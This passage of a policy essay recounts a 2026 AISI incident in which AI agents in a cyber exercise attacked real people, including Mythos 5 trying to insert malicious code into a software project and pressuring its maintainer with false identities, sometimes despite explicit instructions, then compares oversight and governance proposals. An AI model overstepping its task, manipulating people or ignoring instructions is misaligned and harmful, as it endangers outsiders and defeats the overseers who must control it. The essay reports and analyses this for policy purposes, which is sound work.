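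### The test that went wrong in July 2026

On 28 July 2026 AISI's security team noticed unusual data leaving one of its research systems. AISI's *Incident Report* explains that the institute had been testing how well seven models could solve a cybersecurity exercise on a simulated network. It had deliberately given the models internet access and switched off their developers' safeguards against cyberattacks to see what they could do at their best.

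In ten of the 122 runs, an agent went beyond the exercise and acted against real people or organisations. The agent was Anthropic's Mythos 5 in nine of those runs and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in one. In the worst case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real software project and used false identities to pressure the volunteer maintainer, who refused. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, but wrote that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow.

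The agents had acted against their operators' intentions, but this wasn't a full loss of control, because AISI stopped all the runs within an hour of the alarm. The behaviour had begun on 25 July and went unnoticed for three days. The alarm came from general security monitoring, since nobody had set up a system to watch the agents as they worked.

In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) at AISI tested whether the model attacked because it thought everything was part of the exercise. They replayed the situation in a simulation and edited the model's notes on its work so far to include up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test. Mythos 5 increasingly agreed, when asked directly, that an attack would harm a real person, but it attacked just as often as before when they let it carry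 on with the task. In three of 25 trials, it attacked even after they added an explicit instruction not to.

Järviniemi and colleagues call this "motivated reasoning" because the model kept finding bad arguments that its target was simulated. Most of the other models tested also attacked in situations where, when asked, they said an attack would cause harm. The experiments can't show what the model "really" believed, and AISI's original instructions hadn't told it to leave outsiders alone. But the experiments do show that a responsible body needs the full record of what a model did and wrote while working, because asking the model what it would do can't settle the matter.

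AISI got that record because it ran the test itself. AISI and Anthropic agreed to let a few researchers on each side read the complete transcripts, and Anthropic published *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) alongside the British report in October. AISI also told the code-hosting company GitHub, which helped notify the affected users. It arranged for METR, an independent evaluator, to review the case. Nearly all of this depended on AISI's own choices and on voluntary agreements. The Record, a cybersecurity news site, wrote that this and similar incidents had raised questions about liability and disclosure standards.

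#### The same incident under each plan

Under Amodei's plan, an American regulator would probably have heard about the incident and could then have reversed the release of Mythos 5. Anthropic's proposed framework gives developers 15 days to report a serious incident. Counted from the alarm, the deadline would have been 12 August, and AISI went public on 4 August. But the duty to report falls on developers, and an allied government was running the model, so the regulator would have depended on AISI to tell Anthropic.

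It might reasonably have hesitated, because AISI had switched off safeguards that ordinary users couldn't switch off. It would also be hard to decide who should answer for the incident. Anthropic trained the model that attacked a stranger, and AISI connected it to the internet and didn't watch it closely enough. Other members of the coalition would have had no right to an explanation from either. O'Keefe's agreement would give them that right, because it would make each state answerable to the others for what happens on its territory.

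This incident would have been less likely in Aschenbrenner's Project, because he wants its data centres to have no outside connection. If an agent had found a way out, staff would have told the director, who could have stopped the runs at once. The maintainer and the allies might never have learned what happened. The transcripts contain attack methods, so security officers would have good reason to classify them, and METR then couldn't review the case unless its staff had clearances. The director would answer to the president, who would also be getting reports on how close China was.

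Hastings-Woodhouse's rules would help inside such a project. Any technical employee could have stopped the run, the board would have decided when it could resume, and the audit team would have had to explain the behaviour. But AISI found the incident through an alarm, and a rule that lets staff stop a run helps only after somebody has noticed a problem.

In MacAskill's project, the company it had hired would have found out first, and his draft doesn't require the company to tell the members. If a founder heard anyway, it could have used an off-switch, but that would have stopped a whole data centre to deal with ten bad runs. The founders vote on when to deploy a model, but Mythos 5 was already in use, and the draft doesn't make clear whether the vote also covers withdrawing a model. Afterwards, nine governments and a contractor would share responsibility, which might make it easier for each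 to blame the others.

The handling of the incident was flawed, but it compares well with most of these plans. People outside the institute learned of the incident within a week, and the developer and AISI each published an investigation. AISI admitted that it had not revisited its decision on internet access quickly enough as models improved. A project racing a rival state would probably not publish a similar admission.

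### The case for giving the job to security agencies

AISI's alarm is also a good argument for treating loss of control as a security problem. The security team caught what the evaluators had missed and contained it with ordinary methods, such as isolating machines, that work whatever the model's motives are. AISI (2026) concluded that test environments must prevent harm whether or not models behave as expected, which is how security engineers treat any untrusted software.

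Security agencies also have money, legal powers and staff on duty at night. Governments are used to acting on their warnings before the evidence is complete. When the American government decided in June that two models were a security problem, it restricted them within days, whereas a safety regulator might have opened a consultation. A minister who has never heard of alignment still understands a cyberattack on a government department. Britain had one in November, and the prime minister thinks AI tools made it possible.

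An American proposal, *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), tries to apply these strengths to loss of control. Government scientists would work with defence, intelligence and health agencies to sort models into hazard levels, as they already do for nuclear facilities and dangerous germs. The levels would cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control, and each level would require certain safeguards. Independent examiners would work inside the companies while they made their decisions, much as the Pentagon places staff in the factories of weapons makers. This system would pass more of the five tests than anything the United States has now.

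The main objection is that security agencies look for an adversary, and in July there wasn't one. The model came from a company in an allied country, a friendly government was running it, and it was trying to finish its assigned task. Agencies have experience with traitors among their own staff, and some of their methods would carry over, such as limiting what any one employee can access. But investigators usually catch a traitor by looking for a foreign paymaster or a grievance, and a misaligned model has neither. Alignment researchers needed nearly three months of experiments to describe what had gone wrong with Mythos 5.

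An agency that is looking for an adversary can also weaken the checks on its own side's systems. The June order shut out British testers along with other foreigners, and the White House's September request did so again. Both steps make sense if the danger is that secrets will reach an enemy, but they also removed people who might have noticed the model misbehaving.

Defence and intelligence agencies also have a conflict of interest. An intelligence agency that uses a model to break into a rival's networks will not be eager to report that the model can't be trusted, and the American framework would let these agencies help set the hazard levels for systems they also buy. The framework puts the Pentagon's 2025 spending on bringing commercial AI into military and intelligence work at nearly $200 million.

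Research into loss of control also has to compete for attention. The British government's latest budget put another £500 million into a package that includes testing frontier AI, cyberdefence, and protecting schools, hospitals and councils. After a real attack, cyberdefence will look more urgent than research into a failure that hasn't happened yet.

Security agencies are probably the right people to contain a model, but not to decide whether it is fit to use. A government could separate the two jobs at little expense. Security staff would guard the data centre and monitor its network traffic, while a separate safety body would read the model's transcripts, explain its behaviour and have the power to delay the next model. AISI already does both kinds of work, but it has no power to delay a model.

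### The Manchester Compact

On 29 November 2026 the leaders of AISI, which has no legal powers, wrote to the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, about loss of control. His office published the *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026) the next day. *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight* (Faisal, 2026) reports that AISI's leaders warned there are "no known methods" for ensuring that a model consistently acts as its developers intend. The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) adds that the institute sees "significant limitations" in current safety methods and no reliable proof that they will work on more powerful systems.

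Burnham responded by proposing a "Manchester Compact", which he wants countries to agree during Britain's presidency of the G20 in 2027. Its core principle is that "humans must always retain control over AI systems". Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) lists four guardrails:

- AI does what people want, and "we can tell when it is going wrong and step in".
- Developers are open with governments and the public about the risks, and report incidents quickly.
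- Independent experts can check that developers are managing the risks.
- AI serves purposes such as science and medicine, and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

The alliance plans mostly begin with the threat from a rival state and turn to loss of control later. Burnham puts human control first and misuse last. He also addresses his principles to the G20, which includes China and Russia as well as the United States and most of its larger allies. China could sign without joining a coalition, and the same principles would then cover Chinese and American laboratories. A Chinese model that attacked strangers on the internet would be as much of a problem for Britain as Mythos 5 was.

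Measured against the five tests, the guardrails cover reports well and go some way towards independence. They don't specify who "we" are. Somebody has to be able to step in when an AI system goes wrong, but the compact so far names no national or international body with the authority to do so. Independent experts could check a developer's work, but a check has limited force if the developer can ignore the criticism. AISI is to publish details of new international standards before the G20 meets in Miami, and Burnham has offered AISI's expertise to other countries, so the institute may become the compact's technical staff without anybody having decided that it should.

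Agreement will be difficult. The G20 works by consensus and its declarations don't bind anyone. Enikos' *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI* (2026), a Greek report based on Politico's reporting, describes American reservations, Chinese ambitions, pressure from technology companies and a very tight timetable. The State Department has already drafted a letter telling partners to choose between its AI club and others, so Washington may not welcome a pact that includes China. The most likely result is a text vague enough for everyone to sign. Even that could be useful if it included a common duty to report incidents, because governments can share these reports without revealing how to build a better model.

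Without waiting for other countries, Britain could give AISI a legal right to see frontier models that companies sell in Britain and a power to delay their release there. But Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that the government will seek international agreement before it introduces a dedicated AI law, despite pressure from Parliament for stronger oversight. So in Miami, Britain will ask other countries to support independent checks that AISI can still carry out only when the companies, and sometimes the White House, allow it.
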